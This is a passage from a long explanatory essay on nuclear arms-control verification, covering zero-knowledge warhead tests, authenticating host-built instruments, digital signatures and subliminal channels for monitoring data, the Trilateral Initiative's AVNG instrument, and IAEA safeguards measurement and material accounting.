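A dishonest host might preload the tubes to match a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares a set of tubes for each object, including the reference warhead, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. Tubes that match a fake will show a mismatch if they end up behind the genuine reference. The host's best strategy is to make every object except the reference a fake and hope that the one honest set lands behind the reference. With n objects, the chance of escaping is at most:

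1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

Here β is the chance that the test misses a mismatch. With ten objects and a β of 0.1, the result is 0.1 + 0.09, or 19 percent. A second independent round would reduce it to about 4 percent.

The experiment used 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood, seven detectors and neutrons of a single energy. A matching arrangement of cubes gave a flat result. Three altered arrangements, with the pattern reversed, a steel cube added or a steel cube removed, failed unmistakably. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium gave a mismatch that a matching arrangement would produce by chance about once in 77 tries. Philippe and colleagues suggested stricter criteria or repeated tests for differences that small.

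The secrecy depends on the host's honesty. If the object doesn't match, its features show up in the picture, which Philippe and colleagues regard as a deterrent to cheating. But an honest host could also reveal secrets by loading a warhead slightly out of line. Vavrek and colleagues point out that fast neutrons pass through different isotopes in much the same way, so reactor plutonium in the right shape could pass the test. The Princeton group proposed adding measurements at other neutron energies.

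Vavrek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested a method based on isotopes instead. A beam of high-energy photons passes through the warhead and then hits a foil. Certain nuclei absorb photons of specific energies and re-emit them, an effect called nuclear resonance fluorescence. The more uranium-238 in the warhead, the fewer photons of the right energy reach the uranium-238 in the foil, and the weaker the foil's signal.

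The signal depends on both the warhead and the foil, and only the host knows how the foil is made. The inspector has one measurement and two unknowns, so they cannot work out the warhead's contents. But if a reference warhead and a candidate give the same signal with the same foil, they should contain the same amount of that isotope. The developers call this physical encryption.

The team had no warheads, so it built a stand-in from plates of depleted uranium, which contains little uranium-235, between layers of plastic that represented the explosives. In the hoaxes, lead of nearly the same weight per square centimetre replaced all or half of the uranium. The method distinguished the hoaxes from the stand-in with high confidence, in a time the team considered realistic. Inspectors get a spectrum and not just a yes or no, so the method isn't strictly zero-knowledge. The host can add further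 plates of unknown thickness to the warhead, though this weakens the signal.

The group's second method uses slow neutrons, which isotopes also absorb at specific energies. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) simulated it in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, and Engel and Danagoulian (2019) tested it experimentally in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so their arrival times give their energies. The host puts a secret filter in the beam, and the inspector compares the reference's spectrum with the candidate's.

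Engel and Danagoulian used molybdenum and tungsten to represent the two main plutonium isotopes. They compared a cylinder that was 90 percent molybdenum with hoax cylinders that were 50 and 10 percent molybdenum, and five minutes per object was enough to reject both hoaxes. A box that looked the same as the cylinder from the front passed when it faced the beam, but failed when they turned both objects 45 or 90 degrees. In a real inspection, the inspector would choose the angles at random and the host would supply a new filter for each angle, because repeated measurements with the same filter could eventually reveal the design.

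This method works only after the host has taken the warhead apart. Engel and Danagoulian estimate that the explosive around a warhead's core, or pit, could weaken the neutron beam about a thousandfold, so they would test the pit alone. The inspector would then need separate assurance that the pit came from that warhead.

### Where the work stands

No arms control treaty has yet used attributes, templates or zero-knowledge methods to confirm that an object is a warhead. START let inspectors use radiation detectors to help establish whether certain objects were nuclear, but they checked only for the presence of radiation. New START, the last treaty on the two largest arsenals, limited deployed warheads and expired in February 2026. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has tried to confirm the dismantlement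 of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another party.

In one of the most recent experiments, MIT and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory, replaced the computer in the slow-neutron method with a circuit of about 500 simple parts that an inspector could examine one by one. The circuit counts neutrons in two agreed time windows and discards the rest. One window contains neutrons that uranium-235 absorbs strongly, and the other contains neutrons that neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 absorbs much. The inspector sees two counts and calculates their ratio.

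The ratio was 0.372 ± 0.008 for a foil of highly enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for a plate of depleted uranium. The difference is about six times the combined uncertainty, and chance alone would produce one that large roughly once in a billion trials. The team used real weapons-grade and non-weapons uranium, whereas earlier MIT experiments had used substitutes. But they compared only two extremes of enrichment, used flat samples, and didn't test plutonium or a geometric hoax. The neutron generator's output also varied by more than 15 percent within some days, so the result uses only the two days when it was steady.

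Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines zero-knowledge methods with deep learning, and a partnership of more than 25 states that is assembling disarmament verification tools. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents prototype software that a state could use to show, with zero-knowledge proofs, that its declared warheads stay within a treaty's limits, while keeping operational details secret. The software checks only declarations, so someone would still have to confirm that the declared objects are warheads.

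Inspectors wouldn't have to measure every item. The physicist Steve Fetter calculates in Zarimpas's book that if a tenth of the items at a large site were bogus, a random sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one bogus item. Sampling only helps if the instrument can distinguish bogus items from real ones. Under the INF Treaty and START, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors, but Seager expected that future agreements would probably have them rely on the host's equipment.

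## Trusting an instrument that the other side built or holds

When inspectors have to rely on the host's equipment, they can trust a passing result only as much as they trust the equipment. The host has to be sure that the instrument is safe and leaks no secrets, which is the purpose of certification. The inspector has to be sure that it gives correct results, which is the purpose of authentication. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, call either task relatively straightforward on its own. Doing both is hard because each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private, in case the other has tampered with it. The inspector could plant a transmitter, for example, or the host could alter the instrument to pass fakes.

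The two sides also need different levels of assurance. The host wants total confidence that no secrets can escape, while the American definition of authentication requires only "appropriate" confidence. MacArthur and colleagues argue that two things protect the inspector: either side can veto a design, and most treaties are reciprocal, so a host that abuses its position will soon be the visitor at the other side's site. Reciprocity doesn't protect the IAEA, which has no warheads to inspect. The argument also assumes that both sides want the agreement to succeed.

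Testing the instrument on known objects is not enough. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, warn of a "hidden switch", a covert feature that makes the instrument pass bad items only when triggered, perhaps by a radio signal or an unusual sequence of button presses. Tests can reveal a design error or a broken part, but the switch stays off while they run, and nobody has time to try every possible trigger. Inspectors therefore have to understand everything that happens to the data between the detector and the light. The metal shielding helps because it also keeps out remote-control signals.

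### Who builds it, and from what

For ordinary safeguards on civilian material, the IAEA usually designs, builds and checks its own equipment, then lets the host examine it. With warheads the host usually supplies the equipment, as the Americans did when they showed their six-attribute system to the Russians in 2000. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, a Livermore paper, gives a practical reason: any instrument inside a nuclear plant has to meet safety and security rules that have nothing to do with the treaty.

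Mayhew explains in *Verification Is Possible* that if the IAEA supplied the equipment, American or Russian security officers would examine it by methods they would not disclose. If they rejected it, they might not explain why or return it. If they accepted it, the IAEA would have to make sure that they had not altered it.

In a joint build, the two sides design the instrument together, share as much of the construction and testing as they can, and each keep an identical reference copy. Neither has to accept a finished instrument from the other, but the adversaries have to agree on every part, which takes years.

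Simple parts make an instrument easier to check, whoever builds it. Kouzes and Fuller recommend a minimal operating system or none, and an older processor over a faster one with features the measurement does not need. Someone has to show that every extra feature is harmless, which adds work even when the parts are cheap. If a part has no complete documentation, the inspectors have to take it apart to work out what it does.

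For software, inspectors also have to confirm that the installed program came from the source code they read. To do this, they have to rebuild the program from that code with the same tools and compare the result with what is in the machine. For mass-market software, Kouzes and Fuller suggest buying a copy anonymously and comparing it with the installed one, so that the supplier can't prepare a special version for the inspectors.

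The two sides' design requirements largely overlap. MacArthur and colleagues list 14 design principles, such as modularity and complete documentation, and ten of them serve both certification and authentication. Only the host requires that a breakdown reveal nothing and that the machine hold no secrets when switched off, but the second requirement also helps the inspector. MacArthur points out in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* that the data may be secret but the measuring system must not be, or the host could not share its full design.

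### Picking a copy at random

Random selection lets the inspector take an instrument apart without being alone with the one that measures warheads. The host builds several identical copies and certifies them all. The inspector picks one at random to measure warheads and at least one to ship home and dismantle. The rest go into storage as spares, under seals from both sides.

A host that wants to cheat has to alter some copies before it knows which ones the inspector will pick. Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector uses one and takes another back to its laboratory. The host's best plan is to alter five. The chance that the inspector uses an altered copy and takes back an unaltered one is then 5/10 × 5/9, or 28 percent. If the inspector takes back three copies, the host's best plan is to alter only two, and its chance of success falls to 2/10 × 6/9, or 13 percent. There is also a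 53 percent chance that the inspector takes back at least one altered copy.

This calculation assumes that the inspector's laboratory would find any alteration, and that nobody can change the chosen instrument after the selection. The second assumption is harder to meet. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, 2010) cautions that the method doesn't solve authentication but moves it to another time and place. The inspector has unlimited time to examine the copy at home, but also has to keep track of a large machine in a foreign plant, perhaps for years, to make sure the host doesn't swap it.

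An instrument's size matters for the same reason. The Los Alamos group proposed a neutron counter made of six separate slabs, so that inspectors could take one or two slabs home instead of the whole counter. But people can lose track of pieces that are too small.

The 2012 paper combines these measures in six steps: joint development, certification of several copies, random selection, dismantling at the inspector's laboratory, joint testing on site, and the inspection. Joint testing was the least developed step. The tests need several kilograms of plutonium or uranium, which the host owns and handles, and the Los Alamos group could hardly think of a way to put a test source into the instrument without the host knowing which one it was. An electronic pulse generator could imitate the detectors' signals without plutonium, but it would not test the detectors themselves.

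### Signing data from an unattended station

The same conflict had arisen earlier over the unattended seismic stations that Sandia designed for Soviet territory. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked on making the data trustworthy to both sides. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) assumes that the sensors give true readings and that each party would forge, change or resend messages if it could.

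Encrypting everything the station sent would have stopped the Soviet hosts from forging messages, but also from reading them. The hosts needed to read the messages to check that a foreign device on their territory was sending only seismic data.

With conventional cryptography, the station can send its data unencrypted and add a short code that it calculates from the data and a secret key. The monitor has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the codes. The host can read the data, but cannot tell whether the code is genuine or contains part of a hidden message. If the monitor gives the host the key to check the code, the host can also forge data. The monitor could hand over each key after it was retired, but then the host would discover a leak only after it had happened.

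Public-key cryptography, which researchers had first published in 1976, removes this conflict because it uses one key to sign a message and a different one to check it. The RSA method, published soon afterwards, works like this:

signature: s = m^d mod n

check: s^e mod n = m

m is the message as a number, d is the secret signing key, e and n are public, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. For example, if n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the station signs the message 4 by calculating 4^7 = 16,384 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. That remainder is the signature. Anyone can check it by calculating 16^3 = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. With numbers this small, anyone could work out d. In real use n has hundreds of digits, and finding d means splitting n into its two prime factors, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable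 time.

The station keeps the private key d in its sealed borehole package, which has to destroy the key if anyone opens it. The host gets the public values e and n, so it can read every message and confirm every signature but can't forge one. Each message also needs a time and a serial number, or the host could replay a recording of a quiet day during a test.

If the monitor installed the key and kept a copy, it could forge a recording of a test that never happened, and the host could dismiss a genuine recording as a forgery. Other governments would have no way to tell who was lying. One remedy is for each side to install its own secret key in the package, so that every message carries two signatures and neither side can produce a valid message alone.

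Public keys are even more useful when many countries share the data, because if they all used a single secret key, any country that could check a message could also forge one. Draelos's Sandia report *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key signatures at all critical stations for this kind of multilateral monitoring. Stations in the test-ban network later needed data authentication to be certified. Another Sandia paper, *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*, describes extending authentication from the seismic stations to the air-sampling stations, which send their results by email.

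### Hidden bits in a signature

Simmons also found that a signature can carry a secret message of its own. In 1978 the United States was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets would have accepted the scheme's reports only if they carried signatures that the Americans couldn't forge. Simmons realised that a signature method might allow several valid signatures for the same message, and that the choice among them could carry information. A choice between two valid signatures can carry one bit, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand.

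He called this a subliminal channel, and in 1983 he explained it with a story about two prisoners. Their warden lets them exchange messages only if he can read them all. The prisoners insist on signing the messages so that he can't forge any, and they hide their escape plan in the signatures.

A signature method that Taher ElGamal published in the mid-1980s offers a much wider channel. Each signature uses a fresh random number k and consists of two numbers, r and s:

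r = g^k mod p

m = x·r + k·s mod (p − 1)

Here m is the message, x is the secret key, and g and p are public. Someone who knows x can solve the second equation for k. If the station puts a hidden message in k instead of a random number, anyone who knows x can read it, and the signature looks normal to everyone else.

Suppose a station using p = 23, g = 5 and private key x = 3 has to sign the message 10 and hide the number 7 in the signature. It sets k = 7, which gives r = 17 and s = 13. The host checks the signature with the public key and finds it valid. The monitor, who knows x, solves 10 = 3 × 17 + 13k mod 22 and gets k = 7. With keys of a realistic size, one signature could hide hundreds of bits.

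Basic RSA has only one valid signature for each message, so it closes this channel. The two sides could also generate the random numbers jointly. But the last digits of a seismic reading are mostly noise, and a dishonest sensor could hide information there too. Even with a perfect signature method, the host would have to examine the package before the two sides sealed it.

### The Trilateral Initiative

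The most thorough attempt to build an instrument that both sides could trust came out of the Trilateral Initiative, which Russia proposed and launched with the United States and the IAEA in 1996. It was a feasibility study of how IAEA inspectors could confirm that plutonium and uranium from dismantled Russian and American weapons never went back into weapons. A joint working group normally met five times a year.

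Under existing agreements, the United States and Russia could offer material for IAEA inspection and later withdraw it. The working group's draft agreement made the decision irreversible, with a few exceptions such as diluting the material until it was useless. Inspectors could not look at the measurements because some of the material still had the shape of weapon parts, IAEA inspectors come from many countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help others acquire weapons.

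At a workshop at Livermore in December 1997, the Americans presented a preliminary list of measurement techniques. The Russians noted that it included only American technologies, according to *Instrument Recommendations for Trilateral Initiative Attribute Verification Measurement Technologies* (Nicholas, Johnson and colleagues, 1998). The Americans offered to consider Russian ones, but the Russians preferred to wait for a workshop they would host. At that workshop, in Obninsk in March 1998, the three parties agreed on three attributes: the presence of plutonium, weapons-grade quality and a minimum mass.

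The Americans built a first prototype for a workshop at Los Alamos in June 1999, and much of the agreed specification came out of it. The second was the six-attribute system of 2000. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) report in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* that both had intermittent faults. These appeared in secure mode, when the barrier hid all the details, and disappeared in open mode, when engineers could look for the cause. Langner and colleagues, who included Russian and IAEA specialists, suggested letting only the host read error codes from inside the barrier. This would make repairs easier, but the inspector would need assurance that the host wasn't using the connection to tamper with the machine.

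Test sources were another difficulty. Inspectors normally calibrate an instrument with samples of the material they are checking, but here measuring those samples independently would have revealed secrets. They had to use unclassified plutonium instead, which might be quite unlike the weapon parts.

### The AVNG

The working group wanted a Russian instrument for the storage site at Mayak. On 30 November 2001 the American and Russian laboratories signed a contract to build it, under the name AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays). The United States paid, and VNIIEF in Sarov, the former Arzamas-16, built it to specifications the parties had developed together.

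Its detectors sat behind an information barrier, and three pairs of red and green lights showed whether an object had each attribute:

- Plutonium was present.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1.
- The total mass of plutonium was above 2 kilograms.

In 2001 the parties had not yet agreed on the mass threshold, and Langner and colleagues expected it to differ between stockpiles. Two kilograms is four times the threshold in the American system of 2000.

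The builders first tried to assemble the electronics from individual components, which would have been the easiest to inspect. But more than a hundred signal lines ran to the computers, and the result was unreliable. *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG* (Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) reports that the builders switched to commercial modules, each with a single documented function. An inspector could recognise these by sight, but would have to open one or compare it with another to check what was inside.

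*AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019) describes two other differences between the Russian design and the American ones. The Russian design used a shielded room instead of a set of metal cabinets, and it relied more on software to control access to information. Software is harder to check than a physical barrier, so relying on it gave the inspectors more authentication work.

Like the American systems, the AVNG had an open mode and a secure mode. A dishonest builder could have made the machine work correctly in open mode but pass everything in secure mode. The designers tried to prevent this by using two computers. The control computer decided which mode to allow, based on sensors that detected the type of container and whether the doors were closed. The measurement computer analysed the data without any of this information. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features*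 (2010) that data could pass from the measurement computer to the control computer but not back. The measurement computer therefore had to treat every object the same way.

The builders also cut grooves into the containers of unclassified test sources, and the AVNG could enter open mode only when optical sensors detected those grooves. This kept anyone from displaying a secret measurement by pressing the wrong button. Razinkov, Livke and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*, add that the system had no permanent memory for measurements and cleared its working memory after every run and after any unexpected event.

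### The demonstration at Sarov

VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG to American observers over three days in June 2009. The instrument and the plutonium were in a secure area that the Americans could not enter. They sat in a conference room, connected by telephone. In the afternoons they watched videos of the morning's work and questioned the Russian experts.

To check that the videos were genuine, the Americans gave the Russians an object each morning that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, which then appeared in that day's video. They telephoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. They also chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next. Once, they asked the operators to calibrate the instrument with an empty container, and the calibration failed, as it should have.

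The four plutonium sources had their own chain of evidence. The Mayak plant made them, and an institute in Obninsk measured their mass and composition, sent the data to the United States for checking and put the sources in sealed containers. The Russians checked the seals again at Sarov. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG System Demonstration*, list the sources and the runs. The operators measured three of the four sources, for which the lights should have been:

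| Plutonium source | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | Mass above 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | green | green | red |
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | green | green | green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | green | red | red |

They also measured an imitation source that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. Kondratov and colleagues report the correct lights in all seven runs. Six were in open mode. For the seventh, the operators used the 1-kilogram source with the 0.25 ratio and filled in the groove on its container so that the AVNG would treat it as secret. This was a good test, because a machine rigged to pass everything in secure mode would have shown three green lights. The operators then opened a door in secure mode, opened the neutron counter during a run, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power. The system shut down as designed each time.

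The sources were an easy test in some respects. They were plutonium oxide made from reactor material, whereas weapon parts are metal, and no secret object was measured. The fourth source had a mass of 2 kilograms and a ratio of 0.10, exactly at both thresholds, but it does not appear among the runs. The demonstration therefore showed that the AVNG could recognise objects well above or below its thresholds, but it showed much less about how the AVNG handled borderline ones.

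Most of the observers' checks authenticated the video, not the machine. The baggage tag and the telephone calls showed that the operators had carried out the runs that day, but they could not reveal a hidden switch. Thron and colleagues list authentication measures such as joint design, documentation and seals, but the list does not include Americans taking hardware home and dismantling it. The 2012 Los Alamos paper also says that the project explored some of the issues of joint development but was not a true joint development.

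The Americans knew the design well. According to Luke, the two teams met twice a year in the early stages, held monthly conference calls and wrote to each other freely. He still thought they should have communicated more and that the project took much too long. More than seven years passed between the contract and the demonstration, partly because of budgets and policy decisions outside the engineers' control, and many of the people who began the work left before it ended.

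### Why the initiative ended

The Trilateral Initiative had ended long before the demonstration. In September 2002 the American and Russian governments declared that the feasibility study had fulfilled its mandate. They promised talks on further cooperation with the IAEA, but Mayhew found that no three-way meeting took place. The laboratories finished the AVNG under their own contract.

Mayhew attributes the outcome mostly to bad timing, since the governments lost interest before the technical and legal work was complete. He adds that calling the project a feasibility study made it easy to abandon. But the unfinished work on the instrument was also an obstacle. Ten months before the project ended, the parties had only just ordered the instrument and had not settled how the IAEA would authenticate it. The working group had agreed that all three parties should design, manufacture, test and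 authenticate the equipment together, but they had not yet tried to do so.

They had not agreed on a budget either. One unofficial estimate put the cost at $10 million a year. They also disagreed about when plutonium counted as beyond recovery. In parallel talks on disposing of surplus plutonium, Russian experts argued that a country could too easily undo one American-backed method, which mixed plutonium with highly radioactive waste in glass. The Americans thought the radiation was enough of a deterrent, particularly since the United States had other plutonium in storage that would be easier to use.

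The methods covered only plutonium, and the working group stopped before developing an equivalent for highly enriched uranium. Since only Americans and Russians attended the 2009 demonstration, the IAEA would have to do its own authentication before its inspectors could rely on the AVNG.

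## Accounting for nuclear material and monitoring factory gates

The Trilateral Initiative never led to a working inspection, but IAEA inspectors were already routinely measuring plutonium and uranium in civilian plants. This work, called safeguards, relies on much the same physics as the warhead instruments. It seldom needs an information barrier, because the host country declares to the agency how much material it has.

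The IAEA counts nuclear material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The agency's total is 230,754 significant quantities at 1,353 facilities, according to *50th Anniversary of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program* (Summerscales, 2026).

### What an inspector does

An inspection starts with the plant's accounting records. Each plant must count and measure its nuclear material and report it to the IAEA in an itemised list. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the list must give the type, quantity, form and exact location of the material, and any changes since the last report. Krawec suggests a similar list for the hardware in AI data centres.

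The inspector compares the list with the plant's operating records and then goes to look at the material. They count or weigh some items, measure others with portable instruments, and take small samples of a few for chemical analysis. The inspector also checks that seals placed on containers during earlier visits are intact and, if there are cameras, looks through the recordings for movements that the records don't explain. Analysts at the agency's headquarters in Vienna then compare the results with the state's declarations, trade data and published information.

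In the late 1950s and early 1960s, inspectors had no solid way of knowing whether a plant's log was accurate or its containers correctly labeled, as Bartman (2022) explains in *Waging nuclear peace*. They could only send samples to a laboratory, which was slow and disrupted the plant, and some material was hard to reach. The analysis used up the samples, so if the operator disputed a result, nobody could measure the same sample again.

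### Keepin's programme at Los Alamos

Robert Keepin, a Los Alamos physicist, returned in 1966 from two years at the IAEA in Vienna. He wanted to build instruments that could measure nuclear material on the spot without damaging it, a technique known as non-destructive assay. Howard Menlove, who joined him soon afterwards, recalls that Keepin persuaded his superiors by arguing that Los Alamos already had the staff, the nuclear material and the instruments. The programme began that December with money from the Atomic Energy Commission and others.

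The laboratory also needed the instruments to keep track of the plutonium and uranium in its own research. The first users therefore worked at the laboratory and could test a device on real material before any inspector relied on it.

The first team had about 15 scientists, and Menlove says they expected to exhaust the field within five years. In 1971 they presented the IAEA with its first portable instrument, the SAM-II, a battery-powered gamma-ray detector the size of a briefcase. It was especially useful for checking uranium enrichment, and with an added neutron counter it could also assay plutonium. The IAEA's need for such instruments was growing, as the number of power reactors under its safeguards rose from 10 in 1970 to 126 in 1980.

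### Counting neutrons in pairs

Inspectors measure the mass of plutonium much as the warhead instruments do, from the neutrons that plutonium-240 releases when its nuclei split. A gram of plutonium metal typically gives off 100 to 400 neutrons a second. But civilian plutonium is often an oxide, which produces extra neutrons when alpha particles from the plutonium hit oxygen nuclei. A simple neutron count would include these and overestimate the mass.

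A coincidence counter uses timing to distinguish the two kinds of neutrons. When a nucleus splits, it usually releases several neutrons at once, whereas each alpha-particle reaction releases a single neutron at a random moment, so the device counts neutrons that arrive close together.

The inspector puts the sample in a well surrounded by polyethylene, which slows the sample's neutrons, and tubes of helium-3 gas, which absorb them. Each absorption releases 764 keV of energy and produces one electrical pulse (Summerscales 2026, *NDA Instruments of the Safeguards Training Program*). After each pulse, the electronics count the other pulses that arrive within a short window.

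Some of those pulses arrive by chance. To subtract them, the electronics open a second window much later, when any other neutrons from the same splitting nucleus have gone. Suppose the counter registers 10,000 neutrons a second, each of which opens a window lasting 64 microseconds. Chance alone puts an average of 0.64 pulses in each window, which makes 6,400 pairs a second. If the first windows contain 7,400 pairs a second and the later ones 6,400, the difference of 1,000 pairs a second comes from fission.

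Once an inspector has calibrated the counter on known samples, that rate gives the effective mass of plutonium-240. The inspector then uses the isotopic mix to convert this mass into total plutonium. The standard counter, which Los Alamos developed for the IAEA, handles up to a few kilograms.

Uranium-235 hardly ever splits spontaneously, so inspectors have to make it split. Another Los Alamos instrument puts the uranium next to a source of americium and lithium, which emits neutrons one at a time. These neutrons have too little energy to split uranium-238, so any detected in pairs come from uranium-235. Fresh reactor fuel was harder to measure, because some assemblies contain rods that absorb slow neutrons and would make the uranium content look too low. In the late 1970s Los Alamos and the IAEA built a collar that fits around the assembly. Its cadmium lining removes the slow neutrons, and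 the rods barely affect the fast ones that remain. But fast neutrons split fewer nuclei, so a measurement takes about an hour.

Coincidence counting is inaccurate when the sample is impure or contains a lot of material that slows or scatters neutrons, as waste and some mixed fuels do. Multiplicity counting, which the American warhead system uses, counts triples of neutrons as well as pairs and can correct for unknown impurities. Measuring the heat from radioactive decay is often the most accurate method, but it takes one to eight hours, and another instrument still has to measure the isotopic mix.

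### From Los Alamos to Vienna

Inspectors had to learn to use the new instruments, so the laboratory began a training course in 1973. Since 1980, every new IAEA inspector has had to take a two-week course at Los Alamos in their first year. Summerscales reports more than 400 courses and 7,000 participants from over 50 countries by 2023, including more than 1,000 IAEA inspectors. Trainees practise on real plutonium and on uranium at every level of enrichment, which few other places could offer.

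These contacts have also shaped the instruments. Menlove says most of the 20 or 30 systems he developed came from visiting a plant, seeing the problem and working on it with the staff. Los Alamos scientists spend several years at a time in Vienna and return with a better idea of what inspectors need.

Los Alamos developed most of the more than 100 non-destructive assay systems that the IAEA now uses. The agency therefore depends on a weapons laboratory that belongs to one of its member states. At an anniversary symposium in August 2026, the agency's head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, who took the course in the 1980s, said, "We need Los Alamos' support to follow through on our mandate." Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos marks 60 years of safeguards at anniversary symposium* (2026) also quotes Peter Santi, a manager at the laboratory, who thought a large expansion of nuclear power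 might require training 7,000 people in a decade.

### Where measurement runs out

Accurate instruments still leave a large gap at a plant that handles plutonium in bulk. An inspector can count fuel assemblies one by one, but a reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel and extracts the plutonium from the solution, so there is nothing to count. The operator has to draw up a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

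The difference between the amount of nuclear material in a plant's records and the amount it measures would be zero if every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, but in practice it is almost never exactly zero. The British trade news site edie reported that British Nuclear Fuels had published these figures since 1977, with gains in some years and losses in others. The company blamed measurement uncertainty and said that no material had been stolen. Random error would produce both gains and losses, but this pattern can't rule out a theft smaller than the usual variation.

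The size of the scatter depends on the kind of error. Los Alamos Science (1980) writes a measured value m of a true quantity M as:

m = M(1 + ε + η)

The first error, ε, is instrument imprecision, which varies from one measurement to the next. The second, η, is calibration error, which stays the same over a set of measurements. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year in 400 batches of 20 kilograms, and measures each to within 1 percent. If the error is all imprecision, each batch is uncertain by 0.2 kilograms, but the errors partly cancel, so the yearly total is uncertain by 0.2 × √400, or 4 kilograms. If the error is all calibration, every batch is wrong in the same direction, and the total is uncertain by 0.2 × 400, or 80 kilograms.

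The IAEA sets the significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kilograms. If the error in a plant's annual plutonium balance has a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, and inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of 20, they react only when the balance shows a loss of at least 132 kilograms. A theft of 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to only about 6 percent. The chance would reach 95 percent only if the thief took about 263 kilograms.

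Drawing up the balance every month helps detect a quick theft. A month's output is 667 kilograms, with an uncertainty of 6.7 kilograms, so the loss of 8 kilograms in one month would set off an alarm about one time in three. But if a thief took two-thirds of a kilogram each month, the same calibration error would hide the losses all year. Frequent balances also cost the operator money, since staff usually have to interrupt production to measure what is in the tanks and pipes.

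The target is disputed. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues, from earlier work by the Natural Resources Defense Council, that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth of their current size, or 1 kilogram for plutonium. The IAEA's figure allows for losses in manufacture and isn't meant to be the smallest amount that can explode. With the lower figure, the 80-kilogram uncertainty would be 80 times the target.

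From the 1990s, Iraq, North Korea and Iran shifted attention to plants that states had not declared. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, argued that safeguards still rested on verifying that no material was missing from declared plants, given how much plutonium was flowing through them.

### Seals, cameras and unattended monitors

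Inspectors can narrow the gap by remeasuring as little as possible. After measuring a can of plutonium, they seal it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement still holds, and that can adds no new error to the balance. The IAEA's traditional seal is a wire looped through the lid or door, with its ends locked inside a small metal cap. Each cap has a unique pattern of marks on the inside, which the agency photographs beforehand. Inspectors take the old cap back to Vienna, where staff open it and compare the marks with the photograph, so a thief who replaced the cap would have to reproduce a pattern he had never seen.

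Cameras cover places where a seal would get in the way, such as a storage pond or a loading bay. Sandia National Laboratories has worked on seals, tags and video surveillance for the IAEA since the late 1970s. Like the seismic stations, this equipment runs unattended on the host's premises, so it needs the same protection against tampering and forged data. Sandia also tries to defeat such equipment to find its weaknesses before others do.

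Unattended monitors measure material automatically as it passes. Plant designs began to include Los Alamos instruments, and by the mid-1990s inspectors could monitor some facilities without entering them.

At the 8,000-kilogram plant, seals spare inspectors from repeatedly measuring the finished plutonium, and cameras and detectors on the exits mean a thief would need a route that none of them cover. None of these devices measures how much plutonium is present. A camera can show that nobody opened a hatch, but not how much plutonium is in the solution behind it. If a seal breaks by accident or a camera fails, the inspectors lose what Sandia calls continuity of knowledge. They then have to measure the material again, with the error that entails, and may be left with a suspicion they can't resolve.

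Underground repositories for used fuel will be the hardest case. Once operators have buried the canisters, nobody can remeasure them, so inspectors will have to rely almost entirely on seals and surveillance, for far longer than any present system has lasted.

### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty posed a similar problem with missiles. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, and the Votkinsk plant in the Urals, which had assembled the SS-20, went on assembling the SS-25. The two missiles had physically similar first stages, and their canisters and railcars looked much alike. The clearest difference was in the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Inspectors had to detect that difference while the missile was in a closed canister inside a railcar.

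Many people had doubted that anyone would ever use Sandia's studies of factory gates. DeLand says that when the negotiators did ask for a system, the team had six months to demonstrate the idea. The team built a test site on an Air Force base in New Mexico. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) describes the site as the prototype for the Soviet portal.

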